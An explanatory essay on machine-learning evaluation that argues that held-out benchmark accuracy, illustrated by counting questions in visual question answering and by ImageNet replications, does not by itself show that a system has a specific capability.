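# Why benchmark accuracy does not show that an AI system has a specific capability

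## Background: held-out testing and the question of whether a system can count

Machine learning researchers usually judge a system by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Accuracy is the share of items that a system answers correctly. People often treat a good score as evidence that the system has a particular ability, such as counting. Whether the score is evidence of that ability depends on where the test items came from. Counting is a convenient example because most people have a clear idea of what it involves.

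Alexander Kuhnle (2020) wrote *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds* as his doctoral thesis, which he submitted to Cambridge in 2019. He starts from the practical question of how to find out whether a system that answers questions about images has learned to count.

Kuhnle thinks most people would test whether a system can count by showing it pictures of several objects and asking how many there are. If they could not find enough pictures to cover a decent range of numbers and kinds of object, they would make some. They might then make the test harder by asking the system to tell six from seven or by adding objects that do not belong in the count. If the system got many but not all answers right, they would look for a pattern in the failures, such as reliable answers up to four and guesses above that.

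To test whether a system could count, researchers collected a large number of photographs from the web, asked people to write questions about them, and kept the questions beginning "How many". They treated accuracy on those questions as a measure of how well the system counts. Kuhnle remarks that hardly anyone outside machine learning would do it this way. Researchers in the field did so almost automatically, for reasons that go back to the tasks the method was originally meant for.

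### Training sets, test sets and the random split

In supervised learning, a programmer supplies examples, each an input paired with its right answer, instead of writing the rule that turns inputs into outputs. A training procedure then adjusts the model's many internal numbers until its outputs on these examples, called the training set, come close to the right answers. The test set is a separate batch of examples that the training procedure never uses.

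Say a team has 10,000 questions about photographs, each with its answer. The team shuffles them, trains on 8,000 and keeps back 2,000 for the test. After training, nobody changes the model any more; the team runs it on the 2,000 and adds up the correct answers. If there are 1,300, the held-out accuracy is 65%. If 200 of the 2,000 questions begin "How many" and the model gets 110 of those right, then 55% goes into the paper as the figure for counting. (Teams that try out several models usually keep back a third portion, the validation set, to choose between them, so that the test set plays no part in the choice.)

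A dataset's distribution is how often each kind of example appears in it. Shuffling the examples before splitting them gives the training and test sets roughly the same distribution. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 questions are "How many" questions, and the answer is two for 300 of them and nine for only 10. A random 80/20 split will put roughly 240 of the twos in training and 60 in the test, and roughly 8 of the nines in training and 2 in the test. A model that gets both nines wrong therefore loses only about one percentage point of accuracy on the counting questions.

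Held-out testing assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is drawn separately from the same distribution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that when this holds and the test set is large enough, the score estimates how well the model would do on average on new examples from the same source. Real datasets need some care to come close to meeting this assumption. If people wrote three questions about each photograph, splitting the dataset by question would put many photographs in both the training and test sets, so the model would be tested on pictures it had already trained on. Splitting by photograph avoids this.

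### Three principles and the jobs they suit

Kuhnle finds three principles behind held-out testing. The first is that if a task is best described by a set of representative examples, then examples are also the best way to test a system on it. Nobody can write down which patterns of air pressure make the word "seven" for every speaker, microphone and level of background noise, or which arrangements of pixels show a dog. But recordings and photographs are easy to collect, and people can label them. With no written rule to check the system against, the labelled cases are the only standard.

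The second principle forbids testing on the training data. A program that stored all 8,000 training questions with their answers would score 100% on them but could not answer a new question. A speech recogniser that worked this way would be useless, since no two utterances are quite the same. But Kuhnle notes that this is a weak requirement, because the method defines generalisation only negatively, as anything other than exact memorising.

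Third, the test examples should follow the same distribution as the training examples, so that the system could have inferred the right answers from its training data. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that was for years one of the field's standard benchmarks, illustrates the problem. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter, the original training digits came from two thousand employees of the American Census Bureau and the test digits from five hundred high school students. A poor score on the students' digits could mean that the method was weak or only that teenagers write differently. MNIST's creators pooled the digits from both groups and split them again into training and test sets.

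A random split also has a more practical justification. A more demanding split, such as one that keeps certain combinations out of training, requires someone to describe how the data is put together. Nobody can do this very well for natural speech and photographs, so Kuhnle regards a random split as about the best available.

### How the method became standard

Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many elements of held-out testing to 1959 and a thesis on handwritten characters by Bill Highleyman, who posted his data to other researchers. The method became the norm through American defence funding. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, Mark Liberman describes how John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, brought most American work on machine translation and speech recognition to a halt in the 1960s. Pierce thought the science was missing and accused speech recognition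 in particular of relying on glamour and deceit. Jelinek's group at IBM, which he joined in 1972, answered the accusation by comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets, using a score calculated by computer. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. All the research groups in the programme shared data and scoring, an arrangement known as the Common Task Framework.

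Many researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the method worked. Newcomers could join in easily because the task and data were already provided, and funders could see gradual progress even without a product. Liberman credits the method with decades of small improvements that added up to workable speech recognition and translation. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a modern benchmark as having four parts: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric and a public leaderboard. These parts do not include a theory of the ability being tested. Pierce had wanted the science settled first, but the framework let engineers build systems without it, and for that purpose it did not matter what a successful system had learned.

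### Visual question answering and its "How many" questions

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. Datasets for it began to appear in 2014, and *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the one that became the standard. It uses 204,721 photographs from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Online workers wrote three questions about each photograph and were told to stump an imaginary smart robot with questions that any person could easily answer from the picture. Ten other people answered each question. A system's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten gave the same answer and partial credit if only one or two did, so accuracy here means agreement with people.

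The dataset was attractive partly because a computer could mark the answers. Earlier work on image captioning was harder to mark because a picture has no single correct caption, whereas about 89% of the answers in this dataset are one word long. The best system that Agrawal and colleagues built chose each answer from a list of the thousand most frequent answers. Today's vision-language models take images and text as input and generate text, so one model can answer visual questions and do many other tasks.

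About 10% of the questions in the dataset begin with "How many". An early model that received both the question and the image scored about 40% on these, against 86% for people. Several groups set out to improve counting and needed a way to measure progress. The dataset already had tens of thousands of questions that seemed suitable, and *Counting Everyday Objects in Everyday Scenes* (2016) was among the first papers to select them.

 

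Trott, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering*, saw that the dataset's "number" category mixed counting with reading a clock, guessing a man's age and reading the number off a player's shirt. For their own set, HowMany-QA, they kept questions containing "how many" or a similar phrase, removed those containing "number of the" (which usually refers to a printed number), and required an answer between 0 and 20. Of 57,606 training questions with a number for an answer, 47,542 remained, and they set aside 5,000 others for testing. The rejected questions included one about how many people a jet seats, with 200 as the answer. Its wording passes the filter and only the limit of 20 removes it, so the same question about a small car could have stayed in. *TallyQA* (2018) described HowMany-QA as the gold standard for open-ended counting.

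The clearest case of the practice Kuhnle had in mind is a model by Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018), in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*. It addresses a real obstacle to counting. Models of the time used attention, which weights each part of an image by its relevance to the question and then takes a weighted average. Because the weights must add up to 1, a lone cat gets a weight of 1 and two identical cats get ½ each. The average is the same in both cases, so the number of cats is lost. Zhang and colleagues added a component that uses the weights before the average is taken and merges overlapping detections of the same object.

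To measure the effect, they treated every question starting with "how many" as a counting question. Accuracy rose from 51.69% to 57.03%. They also used pairs of photographs for which the same question has different answers, giving credit only when the model got both right. That score rose from 20.02% to 26.63%, which they took as further evidence that the component can properly count. The gain is evidence that the component helps, but the improved model still gave at least one wrong answer on nearly three-quarters of the pairs. This makes it hard to believe that the system as a whole counts properly, even if many of the errors come from inaccurate object detection.

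Kuhnle's contrast is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues in one respect, because they also built a toy test much like the one he says most people would design. They generated boxes with true counts spread evenly from 0 to 10, and controlled how far the boxes overlapped and how noisy the weights were. This tested only the counting component, without any images. The evidence for the complete system came from the filtered questions.

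Counting fits the three principles badly, and Kuhnle gives two reasons. First, people can write down the rules for counting: number each object exactly once, in order, and the last number is the answer. Recognising that a grey blur is a sheep still takes examples, but counting can be defined without them. Second, people expect someone who can count to be able to count unfamiliar things. A child who can count seven marbles can count seven buttons without having practised on buttons, and a teacher who wanted to be sure would try something unfamiliar. A test set with the same mix as the training set contains few such cases. In Kuhnle's view, researchers had taken a method for finding the system that does a job best and used it to find out what a system is able to do, which needs a different kind of test.

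## Evaluating for an application and evaluating for a capability

People test AI systems for two purposes. An application-focused evaluation is meant to show how well a system will do a practical job on the inputs that job involves. A capability-focused evaluation is meant to show whether the system has a specific ability, such as counting, regardless of the setting.

Before Kuhnle's thesis, Hernández-Orallo (2014) had already separated task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation in *AI Evaluation*. He thought testers should judge a specialised system by its task and a general one by its abilities, because a general system will meet problems it has never faced. Kuhnle ties the choice to what the tester wants to find out, so one system may need both kinds of evaluation. For example, a supermarket could check how well a shelf camera keeps stock records accurate, and the engineers could check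 whether the camera's software can count.

The two purposes lead to different choices at almost every step:

| | For an application | For a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The job itself | Items the tester designs or generates |
| Need for realism | High | Low, if the items isolate the ability |
| Metric | Whatever matters to the job | Accuracy on a balanced set of items |
| What counts as progress | Any gain that is useful in the job | Acquiring the ability or a defined part of it |
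| Pass mark | Good enough for the job, or better than a rival | 100% |
| Overfitting the test | A danger | The desired result, if the test is good |

In an application, the task usually determines the metric. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a program that detects a rare disease. If 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but useless. A hospital would look at recall, the share of sick patients the program finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. When the system is part of a larger product, the company can also run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others get the old one. A gain of one percentage point may be worthwhile, and the company does not need to know what caused it.

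To test for a capability, the tester picks a metric whose result is hard to misread. A counting test can use counterfactual pairs, which are items that differ only in the feature that should change the answer. For example, the question "Are there six cups?" can be asked about one picture of six cups and another of seven. A system that always answers yes gets half of such items right. Kuhnle expects that a system will reach 100% on a test like this if it has learned to count, and stay well below that if it has not. He regards a gain of a few points as weak evidence that a model has learned anything new.

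The last row of the table looks odd because overfitting, which means fitting a system so closely to particular examples that it does worse on others, is normally a fault. Researchers can collectively overfit a benchmark if they use the same test set for years and keep whichever models suit it, so Kuhnle wants them to check progress regularly on new data from the working system. But if a counting test covers every number, type of object and arrangement in the range that matters, a system that fits all of it has learned to count within that range, and Kuhnle says nothing more is required of it. This only works if the tester can keep generating new pictures, because a system could memorise a fixed set of 500.

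A capability test may measure something easier than the intended ability if the tester has not defined that ability precisely. For example, if every cup in a set of pictures is the same size, a system could estimate the number of cups from their total area instead of counting them. Kuhnle thinks the risk is greatest with impressive but vague names such as "multimodal inference", because nobody can say what a test of it would have to contain.

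### What it means to have a capability

On the simplest definition, a capability is whatever a test measures. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability operationally, as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and treats it as something benchmarks can measure. This definition avoids speculation about what goes on inside a model. It also means that a score of 55% on "How many" questions describes only performance on those questions under that protocol, and implies nothing about counting marbles or buttons.

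People usually want a capability to explain more than that. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe it as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. They borrow a formula from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities:

$P(\text{correct}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as items get harder. With a = 1, a system of ability 2 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2 and an 88% chance on an item of difficulty 0. If counting gets harder with more objects and more clutter around them, a tester who has estimated θ can predict results on new pictures. On this view an ability comes in degrees, so a simple pass or fail describes it poorly.

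Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also separate capabilities from propensities, which are a system's tendencies. More of a capability never makes a system perform worse, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a system that prefers red might choose a red pot holding 100 dollars over a blue one holding 200, even though it can tell which sum is larger.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the most careful philosophical account. It proposes, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. One success is not enough, since a program that picks words at random will occasionally give a right answer. Even many successes may be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

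In their sense, a model tries to do a task when its output is best explained as being directed at that task, which does not require the model to have intentions. They suggest a behavioural test in which the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not. For example, if a model answers "six" when asked how many cups are in a photograph of six cups, its answer should change when the tester adds a cup. It should not change when the tester changes the colour of the tablecloth, or asks for "the number of cups" instead of "how many cups". A model that switches to "eight" when the seventh cup is added is trying to count but failing, whereas a model that answers "two" to everything is not trying to count.

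The full definition adds that the model needs to succeed reliably under at least one set of background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt. A tester should therefore try several sets of conditions before concluding that a model cannot count.

### Always, usually, or whenever it tries?

A cashier who miscounts a pile of coins once a week can still count, so requiring a person to count correctly every time would be too strict. Perfect accuracy is a more reasonable requirement for a program counting objects in clean, uncluttered pictures, because a program does not get tired or bored. Kuhnle sets this requirement for such pictures, with a pass mark of 100%.

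*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a weaker standard. It counts a problem as solved if the model's probability of success on that problem is above a threshold, so that lucky guesses do not count. A model that correctly counts the cups in a picture of seven 19 times out of 20 could get credit for that picture. But the ability to count has to cover other pictures too. If the tester requires success only on most pictures, a model that can count only up to four will pass whenever most of the pictures show four objects or fewer.

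Harding and Sharadin's version is better suited to counting. Suppose a model is shown 100 pictures. It tries to count the objects in 80 of them and gets 78 right, but for the other 20 it describes the scene without giving a number. Harding and Sharadin would discard the 20 and judge the model on the 80, which seems fair because declining to count is different from miscounting. But if the 20 are all the pictures with more than six objects, the tester has learned nothing about larger numbers. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when the model has tried only a narrow range of items. They also leave open how reliable the model must be, since this depends on the ability. For example, a single success at producing hate speech may be a concern.

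Jo and Wilson describe another way to allow for mistakes, from educational testing. It treats a skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks, and includes the probability of a slip, where someone with the skill gets an item wrong, and of a guess, where someone without it gets an item right. Suppose the slip rate is 5% and the guess rate is 40%. A system that can count should score about 95%, and one that cannot should score about 40%. The 57% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their improved model fits neither. It would fit a system with the skills for about 31% of the questions, perhaps those with only a few objects. If the guess rate were 50%, the same score would imply only about 16%, so we cannot tell from the score alone which figure is right.

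Their experiments show that this choice matters. They tested seven open language models, and one was as accurate at spotting words from a given category as it was at recognising sarcasm. A method that accounts for difficulty rated the model's ability lower on sarcasm, because the sarcasm questions were easier.

Philosophers have long known about weak spots in Harding and Sharadin's account. Someone may be able to dance but go stiff whenever she tries to. Training might also stop a model from ever trying to do something, which leaves it unclear whether the model still has the ability. Neither problem matters much for counting. For the purpose of testing, a system can count even if it uses an unfamiliar procedure, as long as that procedure gives the right number for every possible picture.

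### Speech, crowds and questions about pictures

Harding and Sharadin give an example of someone who is suited to an application without having the capability it seems to require. Kevin appears to be good at telling Ming vases from forgeries, but he has only memorised every vase he has seen and cannot detect forgeries in general. An auction house that only handles vases he has memorised could still employ him, and a test on its own stock would correctly show that he is suited to the job.

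Speech recognition is the easiest case to classify as evaluating for an application. A company that transcribes doctors' notes needs to know how many words its system gets wrong on recordings of doctors, with their accents, drug names and background noise. There is no written rule to test the system against, so replacing the recordings with a more abstract test would gain little.

A crowd-size estimator is harder to classify because its output is a count. But the police do not need the exact number of people at a march. If 10,000 came and the system reports 9,800, they will probably be satisfied, even though the count is wrong. The system may never pick out individual people, since it could estimate how densely they are standing and multiply by the area. The right test uses real crowds of known size and measures the size of the error. As Kuhnle points out, a test with abstract shapes could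 be a good test of counting but a poor benchmark for this job.

Several of the researchers who introduced visual question answering in 2014 and 2015 called it a "visual Turing test", although it resembles an application, since people do ask questions about pictures. The researchers wanted a task that would require many abilities at once, from recognising objects to common-sense reasoning, and would show whether a system understood what it saw. Kuhnle concludes that the task was a means of evaluation from the start and had little practical interest in itself. This goes a little far, because a service that answered blind people's questions about their surroundings would be very useful. Its developers would need to test it on photographs that blind people take and questions they ask, rather than on questions written to stump an imaginary robot.

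### Natural, artificial and semi-artificial data

Kuhnle sorts data by where it comes from. Natural data, such as recordings of ordinary phone calls, exists without anyone having produced it for a test. Nobody can fully describe its structure. A few common patterns usually make up most of it, and the rest is a long tail of rare ones. A large random sample represents it best.

Artificial data is data that someone creates for a particular problem or takes from its natural setting to use for that problem. The clearest example is a program that draws coloured shapes. The programmer knows the rules, can make pictures with seven objects as common as pictures with two, and can generate another thousand pictures when needed. Kuhnle's generator, ShapeWorld, works this way and provides what he calls unit tests, each of which tests one ability.

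He describes many popular datasets as semi-artificial. The photographs in the visual question answering dataset are real, but researchers paid online workers to write the questions, and paid workers have a reason to work quickly and keep things simple. Even the photographs are less natural than they look, because they reflect what people choose to photograph rather than what they see (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2018, *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*). The animals are mostly cats and dogs, and the sports are mostly baseball and tennis.

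Such data serves neither purpose well. No real application uses that mix of pictures and questions, yet the data looks realistic enough that researchers treat small gains as practical progress. It is also too uncontrolled to test counting well. If a model fails on a photograph of seven sheep, the tester cannot get a photograph of the same field with six sheep, or with the sheep further apart, from the dataset. Kuhnle worries that data of this type can end up artificial in ways that nobody can see.

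He accepts that this is a matter of degree, and semi-artificial data has an advantage over coloured shapes, which cannot show whether a model can recognise a sheep. A model that cannot recognise sheep will not count them in a photograph. Kuhnle and Copestake therefore regard success on artificial data as necessary but not sufficient for genuine language understanding, and want to use such data alongside tests on real-world data.

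These arguments concern evaluation, and developers can still train on natural data. In 2009 Halevy and colleagues used the phrase "unreasonable effectiveness of data" to describe how models trained on huge amounts of raw material often beat models built on a careful theory of the task. Kuhnle accepts this and points out that it concerns training. A developer can train a model on a billion photographs and test its counting on generated shapes. Kuhnle and Copestake do not propose their generated pictures as extra training data to improve models.

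### Is a capability only good performance?

A sceptic might reply that a capability is nothing more than performance. Nobody can observe the ability to count directly, and a teacher also has to judge it from a child's answers. If the photographs are too narrow a test, researchers can add more of them, along with drawings, buttons and larger numbers. On this view, saying that a system can count can only mean that it has a high average score over a wide enough distribution. Jo and Wilson observe that roughly this view is implicit in nearly all current benchmarks, which equate capability with average performance over their questions.

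The difficulty is in deciding what "wide enough" means. Hernández-Orallo writes average performance as

$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$

where π is the system, M is the set of problems, and R is the system's result on a problem μ. The weight p(μ) is how often that problem comes up. A tester cannot calculate the average without choosing both M and p.

Suppose a system is always right on pictures with up to four objects and has a 20% chance of being right on each picture with five to ten. It scores 92% if 90% of the pictures show four objects or fewer, but the same system scores 52% if every number from one to ten is equally common. In an evaluation for an application, each number is weighted by how often it comes up in the job, so a shop that rarely has more than four of anything on a shelf can rely on the 92%. A tester evaluating for a capability has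 to defend the weights another way, and the natural defence is that counting to seven is as much a part of counting as counting to two. That defence relies on an idea of what counting is, which the sceptic hoped to avoid.

Hernández-Orallo also gives a formula for worst-case performance, which takes the lowest expected result on any problem in M and needs no weights. The system above scores 20% on this measure. Worst-case performance is closer to what people expect of someone who can count, but the tester still has to say what M includes. Ten objects is a small range, but most people would lose track of a thousand.

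If the sceptic does specify and justify the range and the weights, little disagreement is left. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) comes close to this position. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, and groups the items by the information given, the type of task, the steps needed to solve it and the form the answer must take. This separates a capability from a score. After further training, one of the paper's models lost almost half its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because a fault in the training had stopped it from learning when to end a text. Fixing the fault raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44 with no change to the training data.

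Some evidence also suggests that capability tests can help people who only care about applications. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) compared 100 versions of a language model trained to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative. The versions had similar accuracy on reviews from the same source as their training data, so those scores would have been little help to a company choosing a version for a new market. Tests of eight narrower capabilities strongly predicted how accurate each version would be on data from other sources.

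## What held-out accuracy establishes

Held-out accuracy is a sound measure of how often a system will be right on more questions of the same kind, and a short calculation shows how precise it is. Few other ways of judging an AI system come with a mathematical guarantee. But most people mean more than accuracy on similar questions when they say that a system can count.

### From a test score to an expected score

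Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 held-out "How many" questions correctly. Let f be the model, xᵢ a question with its photograph, and yᵢ the right answer. Let ℓ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The empirical error is the share of wrong answers on the test:

$\hat{R}(f) = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$

With n = 1,000 and 50 wrong answers, the empirical error is 0.05. Accuracy is one minus the error, or 95%.

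Nobody cares much about those particular 1,000 questions. What a team wants to know is the expected error, which is the probability that the model gets a new question from the same source wrong:

$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$

X and Y stand for a question and answer drawn at random from the distribution. Calculating this exactly would take every question the source could ever produce, so the team has to estimate it from the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify the estimate:

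- The test data are independent of the model, so the team has not trained on them.
- The test items are an i.i.d. sample.
- The sample is large enough.

Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1963, shows how large is large enough. For n test questions and a margin t,

$P(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 95% confidence. With n = 1,000, t = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. At that confidence level, the expected accuracy is within about 4.3 percentage points of the 95% score, between 90.7% and 99.3%. The confidence level describes the procedure. If many teams each drew their own 1,000 questions and tested the same model, at least 95% of them would get a score within 4.3 points of its expected accuracy.

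Hoeffding's margin is wider than necessary here because the bound has to hold whatever the true accuracy is. An exact calculation for 950 correct answers out of 1,000 narrows the range to roughly 93.5% to 96.3%. The margin depends on the number of test questions, not the size of the source, so 1,000 questions give the same precision even if the source could produce billions. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to one percentage point would take about 18,400 questions.

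The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works. If a rival model scores 80% on the same test, luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The model's 95% score also rules out crude methods such as memorising the training questions or always answering "two", which is right only 30% of the time.

### What can go wrong with the conditions

Independence is easy to lose. If a team tests 100 finished models on the same 1,000 questions and reports the best score, the margin of error grows from 4.3 to about 6.4 points because it has to hold for all 100 models at once. If the team designs each new model after seeing how the last one scored, the margin can grow much more. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such adaptation does not always make the estimate unreliable, and that weaker versions of all three conditions are sometimes enough.

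No one can test the i.i.d. assumption directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it as a guide for collecting data and as a limit on the population that the estimate describes. For the visual question answering dataset, the guarantee covers further questions that online workers write about everyday photographs, but not a stocktaker's questions about shelves.

Even when all three conditions hold, the result is an average. Suppose two models each have an expected accuracy of 95%. One makes a mistake on one picture in twenty, whatever the picture shows. The other is always right on pictures of up to six objects and always wrong on pictures of more than six, which make up 5% of the questions. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin of error for both, but only the first would keep its score if pictures of more than six objects became more common.

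Scoring the questions with larger answers separately would expose the second model, but a random sample contains few of them. Only about 50 of the 1,000 questions would have an answer above six, and Hoeffding's margin for 50 questions is 19 points. If nine is the answer to 1% of the questions, the test has about ten such questions, and the margin for them is 43 points. A benchmark can therefore give a precise overall score even when its estimate for the cases that would show whether a model can count is very rough.

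### From "it scores 95%" to "it can count"

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to psychological tests. An intelligence test produces a count of correct answers, and psychologists need further assumptions to draw a conclusion about someone's intelligence from that count. Likewise, a benchmark score supports a conclusion about a model only together with the assumptions that connect the two. They borrow a comparison from the educational researcher Michael Kane, who likens such an argument to a bridge that fails if any one span fails, however solid the others are.

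They divide the argument into separate inferences, each with its own conditions. Applied to counting, the first three look like this:

| Inference | Claim about the model | Conditions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It would get about 95% on new "How many" questions from the same source | Independent test data, an i.i.d. sample, enough items |
| Extrapolation | It would get about 95% on other counting benchmarks | Similar results on related problems and distributions; scores that remain informative under other metrics |
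| Conceptualization | It is about 95% accurate at the task of counting | Questions that capture the task, data that represent its range, a metric that reflects success |

Statistics is enough to support generalization, but extrapolation needs experiments on other data. Conceptualization depends mostly on argument, because someone has to say what counting involves and whether the questions cover it. A dataset that includes "How many people does this jet seat?" gives weak support for a claim about counting, since the answer is not in the picture.

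"It can count" goes further than anything in the table. Even a successful conceptualization gives a success rate on a task, whereas "can count" attributes an ability that is supposed to explain the success. For claims like this, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two conditions. There must be a theory of the ability that relates it to other abilities, and the test must sample the behaviour that the theory predicts. For counting, the theory could be the rule of numbering each object once, and it predicts that swapping marbles for buttons will make no difference. (Psychologists discuss such requirements under the name of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.)

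In practice, an average score becomes a claim about ability through rewording. For example, a results table lists 95% accuracy on the "How many" questions of a named dataset. The summary shortens this to 95% accuracy at counting, which assumes both extrapolation and conceptualization. Someone then writes that the model has learned to count, without any new evidence.

People can make the same mistake with poor scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, for which entrants submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades. The test data were new and the sampling was careful, so the score was a good estimate of the model's accuracy, but it did not show that school grades are unpredictable. Later interviews with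 40 of the children and their families revealed recording errors and influences that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong network of support outside the immediate family.

### The ImageNet case

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. A contest using 1,000 of its classes was for years the main benchmark in computer vision, and the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers took this as progress in classifying images generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what would justify that conclusion.

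The best evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They then sampled 10,000 of the correctly labelled images and tested existing models on them, from older methods to the best then available.

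Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. One of the best models dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner that started the field's turn to deep learning, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and AlexNet kept its 64th place. A straight line described the relationship well:

accuracy on the new test = 1.11 × accuracy on the original test − 20.2 points

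A model with 80% on the original test would get about 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get about 57.5%.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. The first was chance, but the sampling margin for 10,000 images is at most about one point, too small to explain it. The second was that years of tuning had fitted the models to the original test images. Later models, which came after more tuning, should then have lost the most, but the better and generally later models lost slightly less. The third was a difference between the two distributions. The new images were a little harder, and when the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

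The guarantee covers little, since the scores changed by more than ten times the sampling margin even though the new images came from the same website through the same procedure. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, found that models trained on ImageNet do significantly worse on a version of it assembled from web captions. They attribute this to ImageNet's makers selecting photographs by looking at them, which favoured simple and stereotypical examples.

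The metric is also flawed, because the contest counted a model as right if the correct label was among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would be counted as right. A model that made sensible guesses about a dog in a street could be counted as wrong if it named the wrong breeds. The two conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to absolute accuracy elsewhere, but that the ranking of models still holds and is enough to track engineering progress.

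### The case for trusting the score elsewhere

The stable rankings are the best evidence against the view that held-out accuracy describes only one dataset. If models that do better on one distribution also do better on others, the score must reflect something more general than the peculiarities of a test set. A defender of benchmarks could say that this more general property is what people mean by a capability.

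A lot of evidence supports this pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on data from its training distribution and on data from a different one. The models differed in type, settings, length of training and amount of training data. For most pairs of datasets, the models lay close to a line relating the two accuracies. The line accounted for over 99% of the variation between models on new versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and about 98% on satellite images from later years.

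They also offer a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose a model has to separate two overlapping clouds of points, and the new distribution moves the clouds closer together or spreads them out. If the change has nothing to do with the particular models, then for simple models that draw a straight boundary,

$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \dfrac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$

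Here α is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, and γ is the factor by which their spread changes. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to get. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 95% accuracy on the old data drops to about 87% on the new data, and one with 80% drops to about 72%, so their order stays the same.

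In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a much larger change. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet's contest set, with 1,000 arbitrary classes absent from that set. They matched images to classes by their web captions, without human labellers, and trained nine well-known designs on the dataset from scratch. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, yet the designs ranked in exactly the same order. This is strong evidence that the designs with higher ImageNet accuracy were better designs. But Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to benchmark scores used to measure a model's capabilities.

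### Where the pattern fails

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves, including a task where models had to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out images from the hospitals in their training data had between about 50% (chance) and 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital. Their held-out accuracy would have been almost no help in choosing which of them to use there.

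*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models with higher held-out accuracy do worse on a new distribution.

A strong overall correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and new data can also hide a negative correlation on most of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to say whether a chest X-ray showed any medical finding, then tested them on X-rays from a source outside the training data. Across all the new X-rays, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar and new data was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of the new X-rays that made this correlation as negative as possible, and found one with about three-quarters of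 the images and a correlation of −0.60.

For example, suppose Model A gets 80% on three-quarters of the images and 40% on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Model B gets 78% and 70% on the same two groups, for an overall accuracy of 76%. Model B is better overall but worse on three-quarters of the images.

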